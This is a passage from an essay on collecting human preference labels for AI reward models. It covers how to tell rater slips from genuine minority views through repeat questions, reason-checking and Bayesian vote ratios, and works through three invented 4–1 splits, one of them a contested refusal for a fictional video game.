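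Some of those choices may have been sound, because one argument can be better written than another even when the question has no right answer. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges gave weight to reasoning and presentation. But a developer who stores the verdict as a preference for one answer records a judgment about the writing as one about friendship. Asking separately whether the question is debatable, as Xu did with conflicting evidence, would avoid some of this confusion.

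### Asking the dissenter again

To decide which labels to correct, a developer has to separate slips from dissent, and a single vote count is poor evidence. Suppose five people compare two answers, and the vote is 4–1 for A. There are two explanations to compare. Either 20% of the population prefers B and nobody slips, or everyone prefers A and each person slips 10% of the time. The chances of a 4–1 vote are

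real minority: 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.41

slips: 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33

In a panel of five, a 4–1 vote is only 1.25 times as likely when a real minority disagrees as when labelers make careless slips. A larger minority of 40% would produce that vote 26% of the time, less often than slips would, so even a large minority can look like carelessness.

The developer waits long enough for the dissenter to forget the first answer, then asks again, and the dissenter chooses B again. Under the first explanation, this was certain, assuming convinced dissenters always repeat their answer. Under the second, it required another slip, which had a 10% chance. The ratio therefore rises tenfold, to about 12.5.

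If the minority is real, getting the same amount of evidence from new raters would take about 52 more people on average. It would also require knowing the slip rate. If the rate might be 20% instead of 10%, repeated answers can still distinguish slips from a 20% minority, but no number of new votes can, because both would produce the same expected count.

The chance that a 4–1 vote reflects a real minority depends on both the ratio of 12.5 and how common real minorities are among similar items. If half of those items had a real minority and the other half could produce a dissenting vote only through a slip, the chance would be 93%. If only one item in ten had a real minority, it would be 58%.

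The calculation also depends heavily on how consistent people are. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper on how chatbots use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their choices between pairs of responses after three days. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If each answer departs from a person's settled preference with probability p, and ties are ignored, then

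(1 − p)² + p² = 0.68

which gives p = 20%, twice the slip rate in the example. The table shows what this does to the ratio, along with the effect of slips that come from a lasting misunderstanding:

| Assumption | Ratio after the 4–1 vote | Ratio after the dissenter repeats B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slips, convinced dissenters always repeat | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 10% slips, but half of those who slip repeat the mistake | 1.25 | 2.5 |
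| Everyone slips 20% of the time, including real dissenters | 0.84 | 2.1 |

In the last case, a second repetition would raise the ratio to about 7. Asking people how strongly they feel takes less work than repeating the question. In the study with ten people, slight preferences were the unstable ones, and the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. A developer could likewise reserve repeat questions for dissenters who say one answer is much better.

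Other studies also find that people are only moderately consistent with themselves. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, a 2022 study of image labeling, reports a correlation of 0.788 between people's scores and their own scores five months later, compared with 0.673 between different people's scores. Much of the apparent disagreement between two people, though not all of it, would therefore also appear if one person did the task twice.

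In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, but with their own earlier scores at only 0.579 and 0.419. They changed their scores most on texts where they had first disagreed most. Some of that change would happen by chance, because extreme differences tend to shrink when people repeat a measurement. Even so, a developer who kept the first scores as lasting differences of opinion would have preserved much that the annotators themselves didn't repeat.

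*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in two preference datasets, the typical annotator routinely scores similar responses to similar prompts 15 or more points apart. The prompts and responses were not identical, so some of those gaps may reflect details that mattered to the annotator, which is a reason to repeat the exact question and ask for an explanation.

### Checking reasons and predicting dissent

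Asking a rater the same question again can't reveal a mistake the rater still believes, so other people need to see the rater's reason. In VariErr NLI, annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations, and 83% of all explanations were accepted by at least two of the other three annotators.

In one item, four annotators read that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each advertising insert, and had to decide whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One answered yes, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four later rejected this, including the annotator who wrote it. The misreading was clear without knowing how many people had given the label.

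Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested which signals best identify the labels that annotators went on to withdraw. Each method listed the 100 labels most likely to be errors:

| Method | Actual errors among the 100 |
|---|---|
| Fewest votes from 100 crowdworkers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4's rating of the reasons | 46 |
| Fewest approvals of the reasons by other annotators | 47 |

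A label's rarity among 100 people was a worse guide to whether it was an error than three trained annotators' judgments of the reasons given for it. Even with the best method, more than half of the flagged labels were not errors, so a developer should review flagged labels before deleting any. Requiring approval from other annotators also brings back majority rule. It left 1.28 labels per item, compared with 1.50 when annotators checked only their own. On a contested question, raters may reject a reason because they don't share the values behind it, so the developer should ask them whether the reason makes sense of the label, not whether they agree.

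Consistent dissent by the same rater also suggests values rather than noise, because someone who objects to one kind of answer will probably object to similar ones, while a random slip doesn't predict the rater's next choice. To test for this consistency, a developer can fit a model to part of each rater's labels, with or without information about the rater's background, and check whether it predicts that rater's dissent on new items better than a model that uses only the items.

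Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the VariErr annotations in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to estimate how much disagreement comes from the items and how much from the annotators. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, items varied more (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than annotators (0.30). When they defined it as a reason the annotator later rejected, items barely varied (0.05) and annotators varied a great deal (1.19).

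Annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, partly because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguity. Yet the odds that annotators would reject their own reason were about a third lower on ambiguous items.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared truth. But their data come from only four annotators, who differed much more in how strictly they judged reasons (1.08) than in how acceptable others found their reasons (0.13). The variation in self-rejection may therefore largely reflect how strict each annotator was rather than how often each made mistakes.

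Dissent can be predictable and still be wrong. A careless rater will dissent on all kinds of items, including those with known answers, so those items can be used to check for carelessness. Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators may agree consistently because they share expertise or a misleading shortcut. But a lone dissenter may have a good reason that nobody else on the panel has thought of, and no statistical test on other people's labels will predict that dissent.

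### Three votes of 4–1

Suppose a panel splits 4–1 on three of the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref examples: the algorithm for finding a generator, the PostgreSQL request, and the video game about overthrowing the US government. These invented votes show why a developer needs more than one test.

| | Factual error | Ambiguous request | Contested refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dissenter prefers | The sieve of Eratosthenes | The server's description of itself | The refusal |
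| Likely answer when asked again | The same | Either one | The same |
| Reason | "It names a standard algorithm" | "The user asked it to play a server" | "Games like this make violence look acceptable" |
| Response of other raters | The algorithm finds primes, not generators | That reading is reasonable too | They understand but disagree |
| What may predict the dissent | Little training in mathematics | Little about the person | Votes on other refusals |
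| What to record | The corrected label | Both readings and who accepts each | The split and the reason |

Asking the raters again would mislead the developer on the first two items. The person who chose the sieve will probably choose it again. That would raise the ratio to 12.5 in favor of a real minority, even though the label is wrong. If another rater explains what the sieve does, the dissenter can withdraw the vote. Retraining on the model's own labels would also do what Das and colleagues intend here, provided that most raters recognize the mistake on similar items.

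The person who preferred the server's description accepts both answers, so they may switch to the command prompt on the second try. A developer who assumes that convinced dissenters always repeat their answer would rule out a real minority and record the switch as a slip. A rating form that allows more than one acceptable label would immediately show that the person accepts both.

On the refusal, all the tests suggest that the dissent reflects a value rather than noise. The dissenter repeats the answer, gives a reason that the others understand, and has voted similarly on other violent games. The developer may still train the chatbot to help with the game, since four of five people wanted it to and the request is for fiction. But the next judge should be trained on the votes, not on that decision. Five votes are too few to tell a 20% minority from a 40% one, so the developer should also collect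 the next human labels on this item.
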